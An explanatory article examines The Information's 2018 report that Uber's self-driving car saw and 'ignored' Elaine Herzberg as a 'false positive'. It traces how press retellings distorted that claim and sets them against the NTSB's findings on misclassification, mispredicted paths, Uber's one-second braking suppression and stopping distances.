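# The Information's report that Uber's self-driving software saw Elaine Herzberg and ignored her as a "false positive"

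## The crash in Tempe and the problem of false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. On 7 May, the journalist Amir Efrati reported in The Information, a subscription news site, that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg but that Uber had tuned its software too far towards ignoring harmless objects. Other outlets shortened this to the claim that the car had classified her as a "false positive". That phrase has at least three meanings in driving software, and whether the claim is true depends a good deal on which one is meant.

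### The collision

Most of the reliable facts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. According to its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. The system had cameras, radar, a roof-mounted lidar unit, which measured distance by timing reflected laser light, and software that turned their data into steering and braking. One Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At the time of the crash, the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

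At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north in the right-hand lane of N. Mill Avenue, where the limit is 45 mph. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road from the median, from the car's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to it, but the median also had a brick pattern that looked very much like a footpath. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and she died at the scene. Vasquez, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, was unhurt.

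### What the public heard before May

The police gave the first account. On Monday 19 March, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that, based on the car's video, it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or automated, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). She told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim.

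Two days later, the police released the dashcam video, in which the road is nearly black and Herzberg becomes visible, shoes first, only about two seconds before impact. Most people who knew the sensors did not agree with Moir, though a casual viewer of the video easily could. In *Experts*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said that lidar and radar "should have detected and classified her" because the road was open. Ragunathan Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots* that the cameras might have failed in the dark, but that darkness should not have affected the lidar or radar.

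Herzberg did not jump out in front of the car. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, estimated how long she had been crossing the road in IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*. She had already covered roughly 42 feet, across two turn lanes, a through lane and half of the car's own lane. That takes more than ten seconds at the walking speed engineers assume when they time traffic lights, and more than three at a Boston Marathon qualifying pace. The NTSB later placed her about 10 feet into the road 5.6 seconds before impact, which suggests the true time was between the two.

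The video was also a poor guide to what a person could have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour over the following days found the visibility "considerably greater" than on the recording. On 22 March they watched the Tempe police run a test there. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes and holding a bicycle, stood at points along her likely path while another officer drove the same Volvo towards the spot at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the figure from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. An ordinary driver would surely have seen her later, since the officer was driving slowly and knew to look for a pedestrian. But even a third of that distance would leave more time than the two seconds on the recording. By June the police department's own investigators had declared the crash "entirely avoidable",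 and Moir conceded to Phoenix New Times that perhaps she "should have worded it differently".

Uber stopped all its public-road tests on 19 March, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state's transport department to suspend the company's permission to test there. It was still unclear why the car had not braked, even though its sensors work in the dark.

### From sensor to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design for self-driving software as a chain of separate modules between the sensors and the brakes. Uber's 2018 software followed the same broad pattern.

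Suppose a loose shopping trolley is rolling across a supermarket car park as a self-driving car approaches. *Perception* combines the camera, radar and lidar data to detect an object 20 metres ahead, moving left to right at walking pace, and labels it a trolley. *Path prediction* estimates the trolley's path over the next few seconds, which puts it in the car's lane in about two. *Motion planning* compares that forecast with the car's own route and selects a response, perhaps slowing a little to let the trolley pass. A control layer then converts the plan into brake and steering commands.

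Each stage works on the output of the one before, so an early error affects every later stage. If perception labels the trolley a bollard, path prediction will treat it as stationary, and motion planning will keep the car at full speed past an object the sensors detected. In Uber's system, an object's predicted path depended heavily on whether it was labelled a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but it treated an "other" as stationary. So although the car did detect Herzberg, that doesn't show that the software identified her correctly or predicted where she would go.

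Goodall had listed three possible failures in March: the lidar did not detect her; the software detected her but classified her as something harmless, such as a bush or a cloud of exhaust; or it classified her correctly but mispredicted her movements, perhaps predicting that she would wait in the turn lanes. He thought most experts favoured the second explanation, because a person pushing a bicycle hung with bags makes an unfamiliar shape. All three are failures of perception or path prediction. The list leaves out motion planning, where software can identify an object and predict its path correctly but still not brake.

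(Many newer systems train the modules together as one network, which makes this kind of diagnosis harder.)

### Three things called a "false positive"

The term "false positive" comes from statistics. For emergency braking, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) classifies each case by whether the situation required braking and whether the system braked. A false positive is braking without need, and a false negative, or miss, is failing to brake when needed. But people who work on driving software also use "false positive" for things that happen well before any braking, and they don't always say which they mean.

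A "false positive" can mean a ghost, a detection of something that is not there. The discussion beneath 4brad's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* attributes ghosts to stray radar reflections and to pictures of cars on the sides of trucks, which were a notorious problem in early vision systems.

"False positive" can also mean a real but harmless object. Brad Templeton, who had consulted for Uber's competitor Waymo, mentions blowing trash and birds in *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, on his blog 4brad. The sensors detect these objects correctly, and the only mistake would be to treat them as obstacles. The Information used the term in this sense, with a floating plastic bag as its example.

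Another kind of error is the false emergency, in which the software mistakes a harmless situation for an imminent collision. Uber told the NTSB that it worried about "false alarms" of this kind, which the agency described as the system "identifying a hazardous situation when none existed". The objects involved may be solid, dangerous to hit and correctly labelled. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report on a simulated driving challenge, traces most of its system's needless braking to cars parked along the kerb. The software detected the cars without difficulty and drew a box around each one, but from an oblique angle the bottom corners of the box stuck out beyond the wheels and into the planned path.

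These need different remedies. A developer can reduce ghosts by requiring a second sensor to confirm what the first one detects. For harmless objects, the usual method is a filter that recognises bags and birds and removes them from the list of obstacles, though it risks removing a person by mistake. To reduce false emergencies, a developer can make the car wait a moment before braking hard, in case the alarm goes away. This delay applies to every obstacle, including real ones, and doesn't require the software to judge any particular object harmless.

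Even the tidy definition is imprecise, because there is no agreed test of when a situation "requires" braking. Betschinske and Peters found three tests in the literature, based on what the user expects, on some measure of risk, and on whether a collision would otherwise have happened. If a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who would have stopped at the kerb, the braking is a false positive by the third test, though many passengers would call it good driving.

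### Why developers accept some missed hazards

Detection software produces scores, and engineers choose the threshold score at which the car reacts, a process they call tuning. Hackaday's *Fatalities vs False Positives* (2018) uses a hypothetical score for "bikiness" as an example. Raising the threshold makes the car brake for fewer things that are not bicycles, but it also makes the car miss more bicycles. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, but tuning a given system mostly reduces one by increasing the other.

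Software that errs towards braking will sometimes brake needlessly, which creates problems of its own. Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018) describes the slow, jerky ride that over-cautious software produces, and Betschinske and Peters add lost trust and the danger of being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute these to needless braking, and drivers also rear-end cars that are waiting at red lights, so they show only that the risk from behind was real.

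Recent systems still face the same trade-off. The first braking rule in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a test of six thresholds for confirming an obstacle. The deployed threshold was looser than the one with the best overall balance. It caught 99.4% of real obstacles, but about a third of all confirmations were false. In the evening sessions almost three-quarters were false, because street lighting and reflective surfaces interfered with the camera check. Mill Avenue was also street-lit at 10 p.m., although Uber's equipment was quite different.

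US regulators now test for both errors. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires most new cars from September 2029 to brake automatically for pedestrians and not to brake sharply for the steel trench plates that road crews lay over holes.

As a hypothetical example of this tradeoff, suppose a car's software raises 1,000 alarms at a loose setting, 10 of them for real hazards. The engineers choose a stricter threshold, which removes 90% of the 990 false alarms but also one of the 10 real ones.

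| Invented example | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Real hazards caught | 10 | 9 |
| Real hazards missed | 0 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | about 8% |

By most everyday measures, the strict setting is a large improvement. The ride is far smoother, and an alarm is eight times as likely to be real. But the strict setting misses one more hazard in exchange for 891 fewer false alarms, so the change is worth making only if a miss does less than 891 times the harm of a needless stop. That is hard to believe when the hazard is a pedestrian, since most needless stops hurt nobody.

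A person in the driver's seat can justify the strict setting. If the operator catches 99 misses out of 100, the expected harm of each miss falls a hundredfold, and the break-even point rises from 891 to 89,100. Templeton made a similar argument in a May 2018 post on 4brad. A car that misses something every 100 miles, with safety drivers who catch 999 of every 1,000 misses, will have a problem once in 100,000 miles, which is about how often human drivers have a small collision. In his view, a team that cannot avoid both kinds of error may use public roads only with diligent safety drivers. But he also noted that the operator's catch rate does not stay fixed, because the job gets more boring as the software improves, making it harder to keep watching the road.

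## What The Information reported, and how it was retold

Efrati's article was headlined *Uber Finds Deadly Accident Likely Caused By Software Set to Ignore Objects On Road*. Because The Information has a paywall, most people who have heard of the article know it from the few paragraphs that other outlets copied. Those paragraphs contain several separate claims, most of them hedged, but they do not include the famous claim that the car classified Herzberg as a "false positive".

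### What Efrati wrote

Efrati had two unnamed sources, whom he described as "briefed about the matter". Phoenix New Times' *Uber Autonomous Car Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Impact but Didn’t Stop* suggested that they might be current or former Uber employees, since they seemed to know the self-driving unit from the inside. (The article described staff breaking into tears at the news of Herzberg's death.) But someone who was briefed may not have seen the car's data. The sources were passing on what "Uber executives believe" about the cause of the crash, and Engadget (2018) noted that Uber was still investigating. Efrati attributed the key sentence about tuning to only one of the two sources.

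Templeton copied the central paragraph onto 4brad. In it, Efrati wrote that the car's sensors detected Herzberg crossing the street with a bicycle, but Uber's software "decided it didn't need to ...". He attributed this to how the software was tuned. Like other companies' software, it could ignore "false positives", his term for harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag. Uber's executives believed the company had made its system less responsive to such objects. One source said "the tuning went too far", which left the car too slow to react.

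In another passage, which Phoenix New Times copied, Efrati wrote that the perception software was "likely working properly" and that the trouble lay in "what the broader system chose to do with that information". The Daily Beast's *Woman Killed in Self-Driving Uber Accident Was Likely Ignored by Car* has a similar quotation that attributes the fault to "the software that decides how the car should react". Efrati's sources therefore placed the mistake late in the process that runs from sensing to braking.

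This seems to conflict with the popular version of the story. Mistaking a woman with a bicycle for a plastic bag is a labelling error, and labelling is the job of the software that was "likely working properly". The two accounts can be reconciled if Uber had a separate filter after the labelling stage that discarded objects the perception software had detected well enough. Hot Air's *Self-driving Uber involved in fatal crash sensed pedestrian* (2018) quoted a Gizmodo passage describing something similar, a system that "determines which objects around the car can be safely ignored". But none of the widely copied paragraphs explain how such a filter worked, what label the software gave Herzberg, or how many seconds passed between detection and impact.

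In a comment on 4brad that evening, a reader called Dan complained that the leak didn't identify which sensors were confused. He wrote that it "seems intended" to suggest that Uber could fix everything by turning up the sensitivity, and he expected the real cause to be something else. He was guessing about the motive, but the account came from people relaying the company's view, and a badly chosen setting is a much more comfortable explanation for a company than software that cannot cope with a person pushing a bicycle.

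Efrati also explained why Uber would want less cautious software. In a paragraph that Hot Air copied, he wrote that the company was trying to build a car that was "comfortable to ride in". People who had recently ridden in cars from Waymo and from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, described jerky rides and "sudden pumping of the brakes" with no threat in sight. Naked Security's *Uber car software detected woman before fatal crash but failed to stop* repeats his examples of Cruise cars slowing or stopping for a roadside bush or a pole dividing two lanes. According to Efrati, Uber's position was that a prototype that constantly slams on its brakes is also dangerous.

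In the same paragraph he used "false positives" more broadly than in the plastic-bag passage, to include moving objects "that aren't really there", or ghosts. Anyone retelling the article could therefore take the term in either sense.

Silicon Republic (2018) quotes Efrati's statement that Uber "had been racing to meet an end-of-year internal goal" of carrying customers around the Phoenix area with nobody behind the wheel. Phoenix New Times reported that Uber planned to run these cars only in "good weather". It also wrote that Uber made its cars react less vigorously as it worked towards the goal, which links the two in time but could easily be read as saying that the deadline caused the change.

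Efrati's last claim, that the operator had not been watching the road, was already public from the police video.

### Uber's reply

Uber gave every outlet much the same statement, which Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash* prints in full. The company said it was cooperating with the NTSB and, out of respect for that process, "can't comment on the specifics of the incident". It said it had begun a "top-to-bottom safety review" of the self-driving programme, from the system itself to the training of operators, and had brought in Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chair, to advise on its "overall safety culture". Hart had been running the NTSB when it opened its investigation of a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal's *Uber Hires Ex-Regulator for Safety Advice; Website Says Software Flaw Caused Accident*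 (2018).

Phoenix New Times asked Uber whether anything in Efrati's article was unreliable or false. Uber replied with its standard statement, and the paper reported that Uber "didn't refute any of the findings". That is accurate, but it is very weak evidence that the findings were right, because Uber had good reason to give the same answer whether Efrati's account was true, half true or wrong. The NTSB does not like companies to discuss a crash while it is investigating. In the Fortune story *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, Meyer (2018) recalled what had just happened to Tesla. After a driver died in one of its cars that March, Tesla publicly blamed him, although the NTSB had warned the company not to make statements about the cause, and the agency removed Tesla from the investigation.

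The appointment and the leak became public on the same day, and some outlets reported them as connected. SiliconANGLE's *Uber appoints former NTSB head after it finds software caused fatal crash* (2018) presents Hart's hiring as a response to the discovery of a fault, but Uber mentioned no such discovery in its statement.

### From a slow reaction to no reaction

Other outlets began retelling the report within hours. CNET published *Uber's fatal self-driving crash reportedly caused by software* (2018) at 11:29 a.m. Pacific time on 7 May. Some later writers plainly worked from each other's stories. Hot Air took much of its account from Gizmodo. *Uber Vehicle Saw But Ignored Woman It Struck, Report Says* (gollum123, 2018), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, opens with a sentence that also appears word for word in Engadget's story.

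The three expressions that other outlets repeated most were "ignore", "decided" and "false positives", all of which came from Efrati. The Information's headline already described software "Set to Ignore Objects On Road", and a reader stopped by the paywall would have seen that headline without the more careful paragraph below it. The other outlets mostly changed what the words applied to and dropped the qualifications around them.

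The first qualification that retellings dropped was "right away". Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* says the software decided that the car "didn't need to react". The summary at the top of Business Insider India's *Uber has hired a former head of the national transportation safety agency* (2018) says the software decided that "no reaction was needed", but the article below it keeps "right away".

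Other writers described the car's failure to react as a choice between particular manoeuvres. Tangermann's headline, *Uber's Self-Driving Car May Have "Decided" Not to Swerve*, refers to swerving, which the central paragraph of Efrati's article does not mention. Chang, in *Did Uber's self-driving prototype decide not to avoid the pedestrian it struck?*, wrote that the car may have "decided against taking evasive measures". Car Throttle's *Uber's Autonomous Car Detected The Pedestrian It Hit, Decided Not To Act* (2018) states the decision as fact.

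Highways Magazine's *Driverless Uber software "chose to ignore pedestrian"* (2018) uses quotation marks in its headline, which suggests that somebody had used those words. The article quotes Efrati's paragraph accurately and at length, but the paragraph does not contain them.

Efrati's wording better fits a car that reacted too late, but most of the retellings describe one that was never going to react. The two are easy to confuse, because the police had reported that the car never slowed, and either failure would have looked the same to a bystander. But engineers would look for a different fault in each case. If the car reacted too late, they would look for a delay, or a threshold that Herzberg crossed too late, and if it was never going to react, they would look for whatever removed her from the list of obstacles.

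### From a setting to a verdict on one person

Efrati wrote that the software was less ready to react to harmless objects in general and that, as a result, the car reacted too slowly to Herzberg. About a dozen outlets added that the software had examined her in particular and judged her to be a false positive. Ars Technica wrote that it had classified her as one. The Outline's *Uber self-driving car that struck woman may have guessed (wrongly)*, HotHardware's *Uber Self-Driving AI System Reportedly Saw Pedestrian But Ran Her Over* and Willems's *Self-driving Uber Vehicle Involved in Fatal Collision Saw, Ignored Pedestrian* (2018) make versions of the same claim. Several of these writers attributed it to Efrati's sources.

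| Retelling | What the software did, in its words | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| The Outline | "decided she was a false positive" | The Information's sources |
| Naked Security | "incorrectly identified her as a 'false positive'" | The sources |
| Silicon Republic | "had detected Herzberg as a 'false positive'" | "Two anonymous sources" |
| Willems | took her for "just such an object" as a plastic bag | The sources |
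| HotHardware | "determined her to be a 'false positive'" | The Information |
| Hot Air | "classifying her incorrectly as a false positive" | The Information |
| Chang | "may have flagged the pedestrian detection as a 'false positive'" | The Information, as a possibility |

BGR's *Self-Driving Uber Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Collision* says the car treated her as a "false positive such as a plastic bag" and presents those words as a quotation. They don't match the paragraph that Templeton, Jalopnik and Highways Magazine all copied. That paragraph uses the plural "false positives", puts a definition between the term and the plastic bag, and describes what Uber's software can do in general.

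The Outline went further than the rest. Its full headline says the car guessed that Herzberg "wasn't real", which takes "false positive" to mean something that isn't there. Efrati's own example, a plastic bag, is a real object. Fox News' *Autonomous Uber ignored pedestrian it fatally hit, report says* (2018) opens with the claim that the car "was programmed to ignore her", which suggests that Uber intended it to ignore Herzberg in particular. Two paragraphs later, the same story describes a badly set threshold for dismissing objects, which is much closer to what Efrati wrote.

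The extra step was understandable. If engineers tune a system to react less to plastic bags, and it then reacts too slowly to a woman, it has in some sense treated her as it would treat a bag. Most readers would draw that inference without noticing. Templeton drew it openly and gave his reasons on 4brad. A sensor can miss an object for a few frames, especially at long range. But Herzberg should have been visible to every sensor, and more clearly as the car approached, so he didn't believe the system could have kept failing to detect her at 40 metres, at 30 and closer. He thought it more probable that the software detected her and classified her as something other than an obstacle.

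Even so, the idea puzzled him, because Herzberg was much larger than a bird or a bag and moved much more steadily, and a sensible program stops for anything it cannot positively identify as harmless. He considered whether the software could have recognised the bags on her bicycle and missed everything else, but he doubted it. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor, was more cautious still. He told Reuters, in the story that Insurance Journal carried, that the report "raised the question" of whether the software had detected something and misclassified it as "something other than a human". Smith treated misclassification as a possibility to look into, while Naked Security and Silicon Republic reported it as something the sources had said.

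After the NTSB had published its final report, Templeton was still arguing, in the comments on his later 4brad post, that the leak implied a specific decision to dismiss Herzberg as a false positive. A commenter replied that Efrati had written only that Uber tuned the system to react less to false positives and that the tuning went too far, and told Templeton, "You are adding words that aren't there." The commenter was right about the wording. But most of the press had reached the same reading as Templeton independently, or at least quickly, so Efrati's paragraph was probably partly responsible. It mentioned the plastic bag and Herzberg's death two sentences apart without stating how they were connected.

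The phrase "false positive" also confused people who knew what it meant. One Slashdot commenter objected that the crash was a false negative, which is correct by the usual definition for emergency braking. "False positive" makes sense here only if it means that the software wrongly treated a correct detection as a false one, and few retellings explained this.

### From a belief to a finding

Efrati heard about the cause from sources who were relaying what Uber's executives believed. Retellings tended to leave out the middle step. CNET reported that "Company executives told The Information" what they believed about the tuning, and Meyer referred to "the Uber executives who spoke to The Information". Nobody outside The Information knows who the sources were, so one of them may have been an executive. But Efrati attributed the belief to executives and the statement to "one of these people",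 so readers of CNET or Fortune would think the evidence was more direct than he had claimed.

Retellings also made the findings sound more certain. SiliconANGLE wrote that an internal investigation "found that a software fault caused the fatal crash". It took the verb from The Information's headline, which began with "Uber Finds", but left out the headline's "Likely". Gizmodo's summary, as quoted by Hot Air, said without qualification that the cameras, lidar and radar all did "their jobs correctly". Yet an Australian edition ran Gizmodo's story under the headline *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Sensors Ignored Cyclist In Fatal Accident*, which blamed the sensors that the article had cleared.

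Ars Technica and Naked Security both called the problem a "software bug". A bug is code that does something its programmers did not intend, so a badly chosen threshold that engineers set deliberately is a mistake of judgement rather than a bug. One commenter at Naked Security pointed out that, beyond anonymous hearsay, nobody yet knew whether the cause was a bug, a misconfiguration or a limitation of the sensors. *Uber Hires Former NTSB Chairman Christopher Hart as Adviser*, in Transport Topics, gives a different version, in which "error-correcting software" instructed the car to keep going.

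A few writers kept most of the qualifications. Quinn (2018) put "ignored" in the headline of a summary for Newser, *Self-Driving Uber Detected, Ignored Pedestrian*, but explained in the text that the car "didn't react quickly enough" because of its settings. Edelstein (2018), in *Uber Hires Former NTSB Chair to Advise on Safety*, wrote that the software "may have been dialed back too far" and that Uber would not confirm this. Apart from how he described the sources, Meyer was also careful. He kept "right away" and described a system that was too inclined to dismiss objects in general. HotHardware was less careful, even though it had the original text. It quoted Efrati's sentences about the tuning correctly, but directly above them it stated that the car had determined Herzberg to be a false positive.

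## What investigators found in the car's records

Seventeen days after Efrati's article, the NTSB published its first findings from the car's data. They confirmed that the sensors had detected Herzberg several seconds before the crash. They also showed that Uber had restricted what its software could do in an emergency, a fact missing from the widely copied paragraphs of Efrati's article.

### The preliminary report and its corrections

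According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, released on 24 May 2018, the radar and lidar registered Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the car did not. Uber told investigators that emergency braking was "not enabled" while the computer was driving, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The company relied on the operator to step in, although the system was "not designed to alert" her.

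The self-driving system had recorded no faults or diagnostic messages, so a broken sensor or computer failure was unlikely. This suggested that the problem was Uber's software design.

Some accounts confused Uber's braking software with Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2018) said the car did not brake 1.3 seconds before impact because the Volvo system was disabled. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* credits the Volvo system with recognising the emergency, which it could not have done while switched off.

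The NTSB had warned on the first page of its preliminary report that it might correct its findings, and it did so in November 2019. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, by the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic, and the final report that followed both put the moment of recognition at 1.2 seconds before impact. They also show that Uber's software could brake in an emergency after all, but only after a delay, up to a limit, and only if braking would prevent the collision. The system did sound an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use.

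### The last 5.6 seconds

The investigators built their timeline from the log and a playback of the sensor data, both supplied by Uber. Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's movements separately, and the NTSB found that the two sets of data agreed. This is a good check on the speeds, but the Volvo modules held nothing that could confirm how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
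|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | No prediction; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; from 3.9 s, along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; from 2.5 s, along the left lane |
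| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully on the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully on the car's path; gradual slowdown planned, alert sounded |

The car was slowing slightly just before impact because its route turned right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact had started before she took over.

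### Why the software mispredicted her path

The software predicted an object's path from the goal assigned to its label and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For a vehicle or a bicycle, the goal was normally to continue along its lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software considered such an object a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

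Each time the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history, and a single position does not show which way somebody is walking. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, Herzberg's label changed several times, and after each change the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction required the car to brake.

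The lost history probably doesn't fully explain the wrong prediction. The bicycle label lasted from 2.6 seconds before impact until about 1.5, so the software had a second of new history, during which Herzberg must have walked more than a metre sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The NTSB did not describe how the software weighed an object's goal against its history, but the assumed goal seems to have counted for more.

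Templeton had guessed something close to this on the day the preliminary report came out. In the comments beneath *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018), he suggested that the software had taken Herzberg for a cyclist riding up the left lane, whom a car about to turn right could pass. A commenter called Anthony objected that this would contradict the lidar data, which must have shown her moving across the road. The log supports Templeton, since the software repeatedly made predictions that contradicted her movement.

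Labelling Herzberg correctly would have helped only to a degree. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it assigned them no goal, but it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction if the label stayed the same. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB seems to say this in one passage, where it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. But the agency also described how the software handled pedestrians in the middle of a block, which would make little sense if the software could never recognise them there.

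Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber had trained the operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software finally treated Herzberg as an obstacle, but it again classified her as "other" and so treated her as stationary. It planned to steer around her on the right. But Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the planned path led towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to steer around her.

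### The one-second delay

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which braking builds up, so it is higher when a driver stamps on the pedal than when they squeeze it.

In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

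This procedure almost guaranteed that the car would never brake hard for an obstacle that stayed in its way. The delay began only when the car already needed to brake harder than the limits allowed, and each metre it travelled during the delay increased the braking required. When the delay began, stopping short of Herzberg would have required a deceleration of roughly 8.4 m/s². When the delay ended, the required deceleration had risen to about 46 m/s², five times what the car could manage on that road. The car could brake hard after the delay only if the danger had eased, for example because a car that had stopped sharply in front had moved off again.

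Uber told the NTSB it added the delay because false alarms could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. But the delay applied to every emergency, including when a car ahead braked suddenly or a pedestrian darted out from behind something.

The published log has no "false positive" label. The closest label was "other", which meant that an object was unknown, not that it was harmless. The log is only a selection, so the software could have had another internal flag, but the NTSB's description of the software doesn't mention a filter for harmless objects. The NTSB did use the phrase in its final report, writing that Uber suppressed braking "to reduce false positives", but there it meant emergencies that were not real.

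The final report states that the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger without help. IEEE Spectrum incorrectly reported that the system gave an alert at that point.

The NTSB accepted that a brief pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system that is bound to make errors. It objected to combining the pause with a rule against braking to soften a crash, which removed protection when it was most needed. Templeton thought that Uber might reasonably leave hard braking to a human if the software would otherwise brake hard for false alarms several times a day. But he also argued that false alarms become rarer as an object gets closer, so there must be a distance at which even an unreliable system should brake. Anthony asked why the car had not at least braked gently, which would have done little harm if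 the alarm was false. Uber's design allowed gentle braking, but only after the one-second pause.

### How much speed the car could have lost

The logged speeds allow an idealised estimate of the car's stopping distance, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 27 metres, more than it had. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance to Herzberg.

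| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 30 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | stops just short of her |

The jerk limit makes a large difference because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. The higher figure in that row assumes that braking started from zero, and the lower one assumes that the car was already slowing gently for the turn. So if Uber had removed only the delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more, unless she had got clear.

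Braking would also have given her slightly longer to do so, because the car would have arrived later. Braking at a constant 7 m/s², it would have taken about 1.6 seconds to reach her instead of 1.2, enough for her to walk about another 60 centimetres. Freethink's *Emergency braking was disabled during self-driving Uber fatality* estimates that full braking would have stretched the time to 2.2 seconds, and suggests that she might have been across the lane by then.

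Earlier estimates were mostly more hopeful, partly because the people making them had only the preliminary report and did not know about the jerk limit. Templeton calculated that the car could have stopped with inches to spare or barely touched her, but he assumed a speed of 38 mph. At the logged speed, the same braking would take about 28 metres instead of 22. Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in 1.3 seconds. Freethink estimated a final speed of 14 to 18 mph and a risk of death below 5%, compared with around 50% at 40 mph. Humphreys and Freethink both calculated the car's speed after 1.3 seconds of braking, when it would still have been several metres short of Herzberg, so on their own assumptions they somewhat overestimated the speed of any impact.

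The delay lasted one second, but it mattered less than the 4.4 seconds before it, when the software had detected Herzberg but predicted no collision. Even within both of Uber's limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph can stop in about 42 metres, and Herzberg was roughly 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly then, just after it first labelled her a bicycle, the car could have stopped without an emergency and so without the delay. If it had done so 4 seconds before impact, the car would have needed to brake at less than 3 m/s².

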